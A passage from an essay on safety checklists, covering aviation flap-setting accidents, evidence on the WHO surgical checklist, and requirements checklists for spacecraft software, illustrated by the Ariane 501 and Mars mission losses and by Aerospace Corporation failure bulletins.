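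The aircraft also had an automatic warning for this mistake, but the warning unit had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat but could not establish why it happened. Someone might have opened the breaker, it might have tripped unnoticed, or it might have looked closed without conducting current. The before-start checklist included the breakers, but the first officer spent no more than two seconds checking the panels behind the captain.

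The power loss was harder to notice because the manufacturer had designed the warning unit's failure light to respond to faults inside the unit, not to a loss of incoming power. The NTSB wanted the light to respond to both, and noted that this would match the original failure mode and effects analysis, which the FAA had approved when it certified the aircraft.

Two other Northwest first officers told investigators that they had seen the flaps extended as the aircraft went past, but the flight recorder and the wreckage showed that the flaps were retracted. The NTSB noted that it was getting dark. The witnesses may also have seen what they expected to see, since pilots know that flaps are normally extended for take-off.

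#### Delta 1141, Dallas-Fort Worth, 1988

A year later, on 31 August 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed after taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth with its flaps and slats retracted. Fourteen of the 108 people on board died. This crew did read the item aloud. Air traffic control had unexpectedly moved them ahead of other aircraft while they were running their checklists, and they were hurrying. The second officer called "flaps", and in less than a second the first officer gave the full, correct response: "fifteen, fifteen, green light." The NTSB considered that too little time to do what the response required.

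The response already had the specific wording that Degani and Wiener recommend, but it failed because the right answer hardly ever changed. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* to the FAA, the flaps were usually at 15 degrees for take-off and the slat light was always green, so crews could easily recite the answer from habit. At the hearing, the first and second officers both recalled other occasions when crew members had answered the flap challenge based on what they expected. A stated value protects better when the person answering cannot predict it, as with an altimeter setting that changes with the weather.

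Delta's warning horn also stayed silent. Investigators found contamination around and inside a switch on one of the throttle mechanisms, and a bent tab that could slide past the switch without pressing it. Boeing's maintenance manual limited how far mechanics could bend the tab, but a separate service bulletin did not. Three weeks before the crash, an inspector had recorded that the horn was weak and intermittent. Mechanics replaced the horn, which was the easiest part to reach, and the system then passed a test, although the old horn worked normally in the workshop.

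After the Detroit crash, the FAA wrote a bulletin telling its inspectors to review airlines' take-off warning systems and checklists. Headquarters approved it in June 1988. The office responsible for Delta received it on 30 August, the day before the Delta crash, and the inspector posted it to the airline two weeks after the crash. The NTSB thought faster handling might have revealed the fault. It recommended that 727 crews test the warning before every flight.

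#### Spanair 5022, Madrid, 2008

Twenty years after Dallas, on 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had set the flaps correctly, to 11 degrees, when they first left the gate that afternoon, according to FlightGlobal's report of the investigators' preliminary information. They then turned back for repairs because an air temperature probe was reading high. After an hour's delay, they taxied out again without extending the flaps (Lacagnina, 2012).

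The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, drawing on the official findings, lists four opportunities the crew had to avoid or catch this. As at Detroit, they skipped checks. During the after-start checklist they neither moved the flap lever nor cross-checked the lever and its lights, and they left out the flap check in the take-off briefing, which was part of the taxi checklist. As at Dallas, they went through the final items on the last list before take-off without really looking at the instruments. Flaps were on several lists, but the same interrupted and delayed crew had to do every check.

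The warning system failed again, and investigators could not reliably establish why, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The official report, CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2022), includes three successive analyses of a relay in the system that detects whether the aircraft is on the ground. A fault in that relay could have explained both the overheated probe and the silent warning. If so, the mechanics dealt with the overheating that had stopped the flight but not with the warning failure, which nobody could see.

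Crews and investigators had already seen both parts of the accident before it happened. CIAIAC (2022) also describes a 2007 flight from Lanzarote to Barcelona on a closely related aircraft. The crew did not extend the flaps, had not tested the warning system as their checklist required, and missed an open circuit breaker connected with the same ground-sensing function. That aircraft landed safely. In all these cases the checklist already included the flaps, so adding an item for them would have changed nothing. In the terms of the earlier formula, coverage was complete, and the failures were in examining the item and in seeing what was there.

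### What accident records leave out

Researchers at NASA looked at the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them (19%), the crew had forgotten a critical task and the checklist had not caught the omission. The Detroit and Dallas accidents fit that description, as does a 1994 accident at New York's LaGuardia airport, in which a Continental Airlines crew left the heating for their airspeed probes off and overran the runway while abandoning the take-off.

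Other counts give different proportions because they cover different sets of accidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design And Crew Performance* (1995) cites an NTSB study of 37 major accidents involving US crews from 1978 to 1990, in which six of the eight take-off accidents involved checklist failures during taxiing. Turner and Huntley found 21 accidents and incidents between 1983 and October 1986 in which investigators suspected a misused or defective checklist. In five, the crew had not used the checklist at all, and in one the manufacturer's checklist was inadequate.

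Accident records can't be used to measure how well checklists work, because the flights on which a crew caught an omission leave no accident to investigate. Suppose two airlines each fly a million times and have one crash because the flaps weren't set. At the first, crews forget the flaps 100 times and the checklist helps them correct 99 of those mistakes. At the second, they forget twice and correct one. The airlines have identical accident records, even though the first one's checklist catches 99% of omissions and the second's catches 50%.

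Incident reports record a few of the errors that checklists catch, but pilots submit them voluntarily. Degani and Wiener had access to an international database of 12,000 accident reports but decided against a statistical analysis because most reports gave the outcome of an event without identifying the kind of checklist error that had contributed to it.

Simulators partly avoid this problem because researchers can watch every flight. At the Detroit hearing, a NASA psychologist described experiments in which volunteer airline crews flew realistic simulated trips. Crews who ran their checklists as prescribed, with full challenges and responses, tended to make fewer errors. But his project was unfinished, and the crews' carefulness may explain both their checklist use and their fewer errors.

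### Measuring the effect in surgery

Hospitals know how many of their patients die, even though no one investigates the great majority of operations. The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the theatre. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, check that any antibiotic has been given in time, and count the sponges and needles.

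In 2009 Haynes, Gawande and colleagues reported the first large test of a surgical checklist in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in rich and poor countries before the checklist was introduced, and 3,955 afterwards. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after. In 2015 Haugen and colleagues published *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals. In this design, every group starts without the intervention and adopts it at a randomly assigned time, so the researchers can separate its effect from a general trend.

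| Study | Deaths without checklist | Deaths with checklist | Complications without | Complications with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

Both of Ontario's differences and the Norwegian difference in deaths are small enough to be due to chance. The complication rates cannot be compared between rows because the researchers counted complications differently.

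Chance alone cannot explain the difference between the results in Ontario and those in the eight hospitals. If the checklist had cut Ontario's death rate by the same proportion, the rate would have fallen from 0.71% to about 0.38%, or roughly 400 deaths among the 106,370 later operations. The observed rate corresponds to about 690 deaths. The Ontario data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of death of up to about 20%, which would be valuable, but not with a halving.

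Those who doubt the checklist's effect note that the 2009 study had no comparison hospitals working without the checklist over the same period, so any other improvements during those months would also appear as effects of the checklist. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them. Teams carried out all six basic safety measures for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. That is a real improvement in care, but it would need a remarkably large effect on survival to halve the death rate by itself. Ontario's hospitals also started from a much lower death rate and may already have been doing most of what was on the checklist.

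The checklist's defenders reply that Ontario's hospitals may not really have used it, although the hospitals reported completing it in about 99% of operations. In a commentary published with the Ontario study, Lucian Leape, a physician known for his work on medical error, argued that a government can make hospitals submit forms more easily than it can make surgical teams change how they work. He also argued that adopting the checklist properly takes training and local support, and that three months is a short time for that.

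Direct observation outside Ontario supports the suspicion that reported completion overstates actual use. For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Tsao and colleagues watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time, but the observers found that teams carried out an average of four of its 13 items and never all of them. The items they carried out most often, such as confirming the patient's name, were already part of an older routine.

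A reported 99% is therefore compatible with almost any level of real use. This makes Leape's explanation plausible but hard to test, since a supporter can attribute any disappointing result to poor use. Urbach and colleagues' result still matters to a health ministry, because they measured what happens when a ministry requires every hospital to adopt a checklist. The hospitals in the 2009 study were motivated and had outside help introducing theirs.

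The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, and it found a large drop in complications. But it covered only two hospitals and about 4,500 operations, too few to settle the effect on deaths. In 2015, Chaudhary and colleagues published a trial that randomised 700 individual patients at one Indian hospital. Twenty patients (5.7%) died in the full-checklist group and 35 (10.0%) in the comparison group, so a few more or fewer deaths in either group would change the result considerably.

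Pooled and national figures mostly link the checklist to fewer deaths, though other causes may explain part of the difference. Abbott and colleagues combined studies covering about 450,000 patients in 2018 and found that the odds of death were about 25% lower with a checklist. In their own data from 27 countries, patients whose teams used one had about half the odds of dying but were just as likely to have complications. A checklist that prevented errors in theatre should also reduce complications, so the gap in deaths may partly reflect better hospitals' greater use of checklists. In Scotland, Ramsay and colleagues reported in 2019 that deaths after surgery fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. They fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, but Scotland was also running a wider patient-safety programme during those years.

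A surgical checklist probably prevents some harm if the team works through it carefully. The halving of deaths reported in 2009 is a poor guide to what other hospitals should expect, and ordering staff to complete the form may achieve very little.

### Using these results in design work

Surgical checklists cover known steps in a repeated procedure, so the lower death rate among surgical patients gives no estimate of how many missing requirements a design checklist would reveal in a controller's specification.

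Some of the practical lessons carry over to design. Do-then-verify has a close counterpart: the engineer drafts the requirements, and someone else then checks them against the list. An engineer who uses the list as a template while writing, and then ticks it off herself, loses that second check, much like the crews who set up the aircraft as they read. The completion figures from surgery are a warning to any project manager who counts signed review forms. Requiring an answer that the reviewer can't give from habit would help. For the water tank, "sensor failure considered: yes" is equivalent to "checked", but to write "clause 14 stops the pump after ten seconds without a reading", the reviewer has to find clause 14.

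The silent warnings are also relevant to design because each had failed without the crew knowing. A designer who adds a backup needs to specify how people will find out if it stops working. A design checklist could include this requirement for aircraft and for many other systems.

Other findings apply less well to design work. A cockpit crew has only seconds and cannot stop the traffic around them, so much of the advice on length and order is meant to help them finish the list before the next radio call. Design reviewers can take an afternoon and return to an item the next day. They also use a list less often, so they presumably have less chance to learn its answers by rote.

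The larger difference is that a design question is harder to answer than a cockpit check. A pilot who looks properly at a flap lever will usually know whether it is in the right position. A reviewer who asks "What happens if this input stops?" has to trace the answer through the specification and may get it wrong even when paying full attention.

A good answer to a design question can also last much longer than a check made before a single flight. If someone had asked Boeing's engineers whether the Model 299 could take off with its controls locked, they could have linked the lock to the throttles and removed the danger from every later flight. The pilots' checklist left the danger in place, and each crew had to remember to check for it before every take-off.

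## A requirements checklist for spacecraft software

A software design checklist can help much only if missing functions cause a fair share of software failures. NASA has tried to count such failures. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop analysed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. The consequences ranged from a delay to the loss of a vehicle or lives. Spacecraft account for 31 incidents, launch vehicles and aircraft for eight each, and missiles, medical devices and commercial systems for the remaining eight.

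NASA engineers judged that additional code could have averted 22 of the 55 incidents, or 40%. Prokop classifies only ten incidents as traditional computer science errors, such as programming slips and timing conflicts between processes. In 47 incidents the software produced wrong output and kept running, as the tank controller does when it pumps based on an old reading. A reboot would have cleared the problem in four incidents.

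"Missing code" is a somewhat broader category than design omission, because it includes situations that nobody could reasonably have foreseen within the project's means. The engineers judged that nine incidents were of that kind, all among the 22 with missing code. In the other 13, about 24% of all incidents, something was missing that the designers could reasonably have known about. A list of known failure modes is most likely to help with those 13.

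These shares cover only the incidents for which NASA could find credible documentation, so they may not hold for software failures in general. The engineers' judgments were also loose. For example, they recorded no missing code for the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, although its software lacked a protective check that the same program applied to similar variables. Counting this as an omission would raise the share only from 40% to 42%, but other borderline cases could raise or lower it.

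NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a bulletin based on the same data, recommends testing with abnormal inputs and faults to find missing code that the requirements didn't specify, but designers would rather find such omissions before there is a program to test.

### From a state machine to plain questions

Four researchers, Jaffe, Leveson, Heimdahl and Melhart, developed a systematic way to look for such gaps. As Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, explain, they wrote criteria that must hold for a model of the requirements as a state machine. The tank controller has two main states, and a table can show what it should do in each:

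| State | At or below lower mark | Between the marks | At or above upper mark | Impossible value | No reading for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump off | Start pump | Stay off | Stay off | ? | ? |
| Pump on | Keep pumping | Keep pumping | Stop pump | ? | ? |

The written requirements fill six of the ten cells. As in Dang and colleagues' definition, each cell needs exactly one outcome, so the four empty cells are gaps in the requirements. Other criteria cover timing, overload, start-up and whether the software can reach every state.

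An analyst can find the four blanks without having heard of a tank that overflowed, so the criteria are more than a list of past accidents. But the blanks appear only because the table has columns for impossible values and for missing input, which the criteria require. An engineer working from memory may draw only the first three columns.

Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and Iowa State University, turned the criteria into questions in ordinary English, so reviewers could apply them to requirements that had no formal model. This made omissions harder to spot, because reviewers had to notice for themselves that a paragraph left out sensor failure, which a table would have shown as a blank cell.

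In Lutz's wording, the *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues has 16 questions and fits on two pages. Four of the questions need a full explanation.

**Out-of-range values.** For every input, reviewers check that the specification defines a response to values outside the permitted range. The tank is three metres deep, so readings of 40 metres and minus one metre are impossible. The existing rules happen to handle 40 metres safely, because any reading above the upper mark stops the pump. Minus one metre is below the lower mark, so the controller starts the pump and may flood the room. The designers have to state the valid range and choose a response to readings outside it, such as stopping the pump and sounding an alarm. However, a specification can pass this check even if the response it defines is harmful.

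For missing inputs, reviewers look for a timeout, which limits how long the software waits for an expected input. "Stop the pump after ten seconds without a reading" is incomplete until the designers specify when the ten seconds begin. If the controller starts counting only after its first reading, a sensor that is dead at power-up never triggers the timeout. The specification must also give the timeout's latency, the point after which a late input can no longer change the result. If the controller takes 50 milliseconds to issue the stop command, a reading that arrives during that time may come too late to prevent it, and the designers need to decide what happens next.

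**Retained values.** Reviewers ask whether input that arrived before start-up, while the software was offline or after shutdown can affect how the software behaves when it starts. Suppose the power fails while the tank is low, the controller's memory keeps that reading, and someone fills the tank by hand before the power returns. The controller then restarts with the old reading and starts the pump before the sensor sends a new one. Reviewers also ask about stored counters and timers, and whether the software keeps the earliest value or the latest.

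**Single points of failure.** The last question on the list is whether the designers have identified every input whose absence can lead to a hazardous state or prevent recovery from one. The level sensor's reading and the emergency-stop button's signal are both such inputs. Losing the button's signal is harmless on a normal day, but it prevents the operator from ending an overflow. The question only requires the designers to identify these inputs, so they still have to decide whether to add a second sensor.

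The other 12 questions, applied to the tank, would be roughly these:

| Subject | Question for the tank's designers |
|---|---|
| Unexpected input | What happens if a reading arrives during maintenance, when the sensor should be off? |
| Determinism | Does the same input in the same state always produce the same action? |
| Age of data | From what time, and until what time, may the controller act on a reading? |
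| Arrival rate | What are the lowest and highest rates of incoming readings, and does the software check for overload? |
| Interrupts | Can the controller lose an emergency-stop signal while it is ignoring interruptions? |
| Output rate | Can it send commands faster than the pump can carry them out? |
| Unused data | The sensor also reports temperature and nothing uses it. Did someone forget frost protection? |
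| Degraded operation | If the controller falls back to a cruder method, how much accuracy or speed will it lose? |
| Recovery delay | After a fault clears, does it wait long enough before returning to normal? |
| Feedback | After starting the pump, does it check that the water rises? |
| Unreachable parts | Can the software enter every mode in the specification? |
| Way out of danger | If there is a hazard analysis, does every path from a hazardous state lead to a low-risk one? |

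The question on unused data is clever because a missing function may leave a sensor whose readings the software never uses, and a reviewer can find such a sensor by comparing two lists.

### The errors on Voyager and Galileo

To learn which questions matter, Lutz examined problems that engineers had found while integrating and testing two of NASA's planetary spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) reports 87 software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that she classed as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. The engineers caught these errors before the software went into use, but Lutz wanted to know why so many had gone unnoticed until integration and testing.

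She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake likely. In 52% of Voyager's safety-related errors and 47% of Galileo's, the software performed a function incorrectly rather than omitted it. The other faults included wrong values for limits and conditions, mismatches with other parts of the spacecraft, and missing operations, often checks on whether incoming data were reasonable.

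Omissions were more prominent among the causes of these faults. Apart from the mismatches with other components, most faults came from developers failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind involved a missing requirement. A programmer who has no requirement for a situation may still write code that does something in it, so a missing requirement can later look like incorrect behaviour. The mismatches came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, typically software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from misunderstandings within a team.

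One of her recommendations was to write requirements for "defensive design", which includes checking that inputs are valid, protecting against numerical overflow and defining behaviour under unexpected conditions. Several of the 16 questions cover the same topics.

In *Targeting Safety-Related Errors During Software Requirements Analysis* (1993), Lutz also checked whether the list addressed the cause of each safety-related error from spacecraft integration and testing. This measures coverage in hindsight, because the person making the comparison already knows what went wrong. No reviewer used the list to check the original requirements and see how many of the errors they would find. Reviewers could miss many errors even if the list had a question for every one.

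The comparison is still worth making, because if the list had not addressed most of the errors, it could not have been useful however carefully reviewers applied it.

### Trying the list on cockpit displays

Lutz and colleagues later applied a longer version to a system that engineers were still specifying. Their 1998 study examined software for a family of airliner cockpit displays, which show pilots information such as the aircraft's orientation and the autopilot's status. The manufacturer planned to reuse the software across several aircraft types, so the requirements had to state correctly what all versions shared and where they could differ. Three analysts who were new to the subject modelled the requirements of three existing displays, then checked the models against the checklist's questions.

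The list had grown to 46 criteria. The analysts applied 28 of them to one display component, whose model had eight states, and five key criteria to a more complicated component with 74 states. They chose the criteria that were relevant at that stage of development. The modelling and the questions together raised 34 issues:

| What became of the issue | Number |
|---|---|
| Engineers updated the requirements or related documents | 11 |
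| Still open, and passed to the development team | 9 |
| Answered in requirements for other software or in design details | 8 |
| The analysts had misunderstood or made an error | 6 |

Eleven issues, about a third, thus led to a definite correction. One of the open issues was an omission from the requirements, which did not say that an icon should reappear once an error flag had cleared. The eight issues answered elsewhere may still have been worth raising, because someone had to confirm that the other document contained the answer. The six errors resulted from using outsiders. The project's own experts could dismiss them quickly, and Lutz and colleagues credit that rapid feedback for much of the process's success.

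This was a real use of the list on unfinished requirements, unlike the comparison with past errors. It doesn't give a detection rate either, because nobody knew how many gaps the requirements contained. Nobody reviewed the same documents without the list, so the modelling alone might have revealed some of the 34 issues.

Fifteen of the 46 criteria in the study needed no checking because the engineers' notation for writing requirements already guaranteed them. If a form will not accept an input without a stated range, for instance, reviewers do not have to look for missing ranges. Other criteria could not be answered yet. For example, whether a hazardous state has a safe way out may depend on a design that does not exist. Lutz and colleagues recommend keeping such questions open and returning to them as the design develops.

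The analysts still needed a hazard analysis in addition to the checklist. They worked forward from faulty data and abnormal behaviour to their effects, and identified nine possible hazardous situations, including an engaged autopilot that the display shows as disengaged. They also searched backward for causes. They used both analyses to derive further requirements, such as checking that a fault persists before the software reacts to it.

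### Three losses

Applying the 16 questions to failed spacecraft shows more clearly what the questions can and cannot reveal. The three cases here are the first Ariane 5 and two NASA missions to Mars.

#### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after the start of its ignition sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number. The rocket had two inertial units to measure its movements, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. It still ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight, because keeping it running on the older Ariane 4 had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.

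The alignment software calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

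The question on out-of-range values fits this failure well, but engineers had already asked a very similar one. They had analysed every operation that could fail this way, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed those were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because the computer had a workload target of 80%. The reasoning about horizontal velocity was correct for Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's requirements, so reviewers did not have in front of them the figures that would have shown the reasoning was wrong for Ariane 5.

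A reviewer could even have answered "yes" to the question, because the specification defined a response to any such error: report it, store the details and shut the processor down. That response is reasonable when one part fails at random, but these two units, like the identical tank controllers, shared a design error. The question about a way out of danger would have been more useful, since the error left the rocket without guidance. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data. It also asked for outside reviewers, and for reviews that weigh the arguments themselves instead of confirming that someone has made a check.

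The board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would also have exposed the error, but nobody was required to run one because the trajectory data was missing. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers used a software model in place of the real inertial units.

#### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit. *Bugs in the Space Program* (Easterbrook, 2005), a lecture on software in spacecraft failures, attributes the loss to a mismatch of units. A program on the ground calculated the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the specification called for newton-seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. They aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars and thought the spacecraft could survive no lower than 85. It came within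 about 57 kilometres.

None of the 16 questions catches this error. The specification contained the correct requirement, but the program did not meet it. A check for out-of-range values would probably not have helped, because a figure 4.45 times too small could be mistaken for a gentler firing.

The question on feedback comes closest, because it calls for comparing a command's predicted and actual effects. Navigators made a comparison of sorts and noticed anomalies from about April 1999. But they measured speed along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, while the thrusters pushed mostly across it. They also did not enter the anomalies in the project's tracking system.

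The obvious safeguard was an ordinary test against the written requirement, but testers had not used the interface specification when they tested the program.

#### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It was not designed to send data during its descent, so JPL's investigators could only infer the cause, though they had little doubt about it. They concluded that the software probably switched the engines off too early because it mistook a brief signal from a leg sensor for touchdown.

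Easterbrook compares the two relevant requirements documents. The system requirements called for sampling the three touchdown sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant. They also prohibited the software from using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. The flight-software requirements repeated the sampling rate and the rule that two consecutive readings from one good sensor meant touchdown, but omitted the 12-metre restriction.

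The lander's legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal touchdown. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that engineers knew about these signals, but that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for verifying that the software was immune to them. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* adds that the sensor circuit had no electrical filtering, so a very brief signal could reach the flight system.

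In the reconstruction, the software stored the false touchdown signal and shut down the engines when it began checking for a landing, at a height of about 40 metres. The lander was then descending at 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4. The software tested for faulty sensors at that point, but the test could detect only a sensor that was still signalling touchdown, and the false signal from the legs would have stopped by then.

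The question on retained values closely matches this failure, because an input from before the landing check began affected what the check did when it started. The question on the age of data fits at least as well, because answering it requires stating the earliest time at which the software may accept an input, and the lost sentence specified that time.

Engineers also missed the error in testing. During an integrated test, the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly and registered nothing. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test of the legs unfolding.

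### The benefit of hindsight

Matching a checklist question to an accident is far easier than answering the question beforehand. Someone who knows how Mars Polar Lander failed will read "startup" as when the software began checking for touchdown. An engineer reviewing the requirements in 1997 might well have taken it to mean switching the computer on, and truthfully answered that the computer would have been running for a long time before the software began checking for touchdown.

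Another difficulty is the number of answers the checklist requires. At least six of the questions apply to each input separately, so a hypothetical design with 50 inputs would need at least 300 answers. Reviewers have to give every answer the same thought because they don't know in advance which one could reveal the cause of an accident. The Ariane board acknowledged that reviewers on a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential failures, and that errors of this type are not easy to detect.

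After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL had more than 50 senior engineers examine the coming landing of Mars Polar Lander, and they built a fault tree of the ways it could fail. The tree included premature triggering of the touchdown sensors. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described how the software was designed and tested, and the team came away with no concerns about it. But the software did not behave as its designers intended. In terms of the earlier formula, the team had an item for the omission and examined it, but did not see the gap.

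Requiring a written answer that cited a requirement might have worked better, because anyone trying to show that the software ignored early touchdown signals would have had to find the sentence about 12 metres in the flight-software requirements, which did not contain it. This is a guess about how people would have acted under pressure, only weeks before a landing.

### NASA's current list

*SWE-134*, part of NASA's software engineering rules, lists 12 features that the agency now requires in any software on which safety or a mission depends. It makes the project manager responsible for implementing them.

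Four of the twelve requirements concern safe states. The software must start and restart in a known safe state, move safely between its known states, finish in a safe state and be able to put the system into one. Three concern commands. The software must require two independent actions from an operator to override it, reject commands that would be hazardous out of sequence, and check that the conditions for a safety-critical command hold before carrying it out. The remaining five concern faults. The software must detect accidental changes to its memory, check the integrity of inputs and outputs, handle errors, and respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent harm. No single software event may be able to set off an identified hazard.

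This standard is binding, but NASA also supplies a checklist for reviewing the 12 features. Software assurance staff must assess the code against them at each code inspection, test review, safety review and project milestone, so reviewers have repeated chances to correct an answer that a design change has made wrong. An earlier version had 14 items, but NASA removed two about labelling safety-critical parts of the software, so at least one organisation does shorten its lists.

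The 12 features are broader than Lutz's questions. None mentions a timeout, for example. A failed level sensor falls under "off-nominal condition", but that item helps only a designer who has already thought of the sensor. NASA's accompanying guidance adds some detail with examples such as sensor failure and values outside the expected range.

The feature on checking conditions before a command fits Mars Polar Lander well, because the software would have had to confirm the lander's height before stopping the engines. The guidance is harder to apply to Ariane 501, whose inertial units handled the error by switching themselves off, because NASA gives "power off" as an example of a safe state. Powering off is safe for a water pump and many other machines, but not for the only working guidance unit on a rocket in flight. A reviewer has to work out what is safe for the particular system at that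 moment.

None of the 12 required features mentions units, although a units error caused the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter. NASA's guidance discusses the loss at length and recommends that engineers verify units and include them in software tests. The closest required feature is the integrity check on inputs and outputs, which would catch the error only if someone had thought to include units in the check.

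## Satellite failures turned into questions for reviewers

The 16 questions that Lutz put into plain English came mainly from a theory of what a specification must contain, and she then checked them against past errors. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that helps the US government make sure its military satellites and rockets work, started with failures and based its questions on them. Paul Cheng and Patrick Smith describe this process in *Learning from Other People's Mistakes* (2007), an article in the company's magazine.

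### From an anomaly to a question

In April 1999 the upper stages of a Titan IV rocket carrying a US missile-warning satellite failed to separate because thermal tape jammed a connector plug that had to pull apart in flight. The designers had meant the tape to stay at least half an inch from a bracket, but the instructions told technicians to apply it "within 0.5 inches" of the bracket. The technicians did not know that the parts had to come apart and thought the tape should be as tight as possible, so they wrapped it too close.

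Engineers then reviewed telemetry from earlier flights of the same upper stage. The connector had jammed every time. Seven of those flights had avoided failure only because the motion jerked the connector loose at the end of its permitted travel. Nobody had acted on this data before the accident.

The company adopted its current routine largely because of this loss. Its staff log every abnormal reading from a launch, and a technical expert has to explain each one. By 2007 their database held more than 20,000 anomalies from factories, launch sites and flights.

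No reviewer can compare a design with 20,000 records, so the company began to publish short bulletins and had issued more than 120 by 2007. Each describes one failure and answers three questions: how the mistake happened, why nobody detected it, and why it made the whole system fail. For the Titan, the answers would be an ambiguous instruction, neglected flight data, and a connector that could hold two stages together by itself.

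The answer to the second question can change the lesson. One bulletin describes an instrument whose power supply malfunctioned in space. Ground tests had missed the fault because the test equipment was feeding the instrument backup power. A meter on the test equipment would have shown that the instrument was drawing current it should not have needed. The resulting advice is about test equipment and applies to instruments with quite different faults.

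The company drew a checklist, "100 Questions for Technical Review", from the bulletins. One question is whether the analyst has inspected the actual hardware. It comes from a satellite that failed because the thermal model of its solar array left out wiring that trapped heat, which one look at the array would have revealed. Another is whether engineers settled the design by analysis before they tested it. It comes from a spacecraft on which a test engineer had set the direction of the magnetic torque rods, electromagnets that turn a satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. He set them the wrong way round because he did not realise that the Earth's magnetic north pole, as physicists define it, is in Antarctica, and the spacecraft tumbled.

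Cheng and Smith think that a single checklist item answered with "we hadn't thought about that" more than justifies the review. They do not report how often this has happened, so the checklist's detection rate is unknown.

The tables list 41 failures of US government missions from 1990 to 2006, 19 of satellites and 22 of launch vehicles. The company classed each as an engineering mistake, a "technology surprise" (roughly, technology behaving in a way nobody expected) or both. Nine failures fall into both classes, and engineering mistakes caused most of the 41. These mistakes include faults of commission, so they can't be read as a count of design omissions. One such fault destroyed the Contour probe, whose designers had relied on a published paper with a critical typing error.

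### Reversed signs and late changes

The company also picked out the five most common kinds of mistake and recommends that reviewers start with a question about each. The first is "Could the sign be wrong?"

Skipper, a joint US-Russian satellite launched in 1995, had its solar panels connected backwards because of a design mistake. Before launch, testers measured the amount of current flowing between the panels and the battery but not its direction. A reading of five amperes would look the same whether the battery was charging or discharging. In orbit, the battery ran down and the mission ended.

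The sign error on Genesis was harder to find. The spacecraft collected solar wind particles, which its capsule brought back to Earth in September 2004. Sensors were supposed to detect the capsule slowing down in the atmosphere and trigger a parachute. The designers had copied the circuit from an earlier mission, Stardust, but their electronics would not fit into Stardust's single box, so they rearranged them in two. Engineers had tested the Stardust unit by spinning it. Two boxes were awkward to spin together, and the team believed the design had already been proven in flight, so they inspected the new assembly instead.

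Nobody on the team knew that the sensors worked in only one direction, and this was not marked on the Stardust drawings. The new layout happened to turn the sensors sideways, so the parachute stayed shut and the capsule crashed in Utah.

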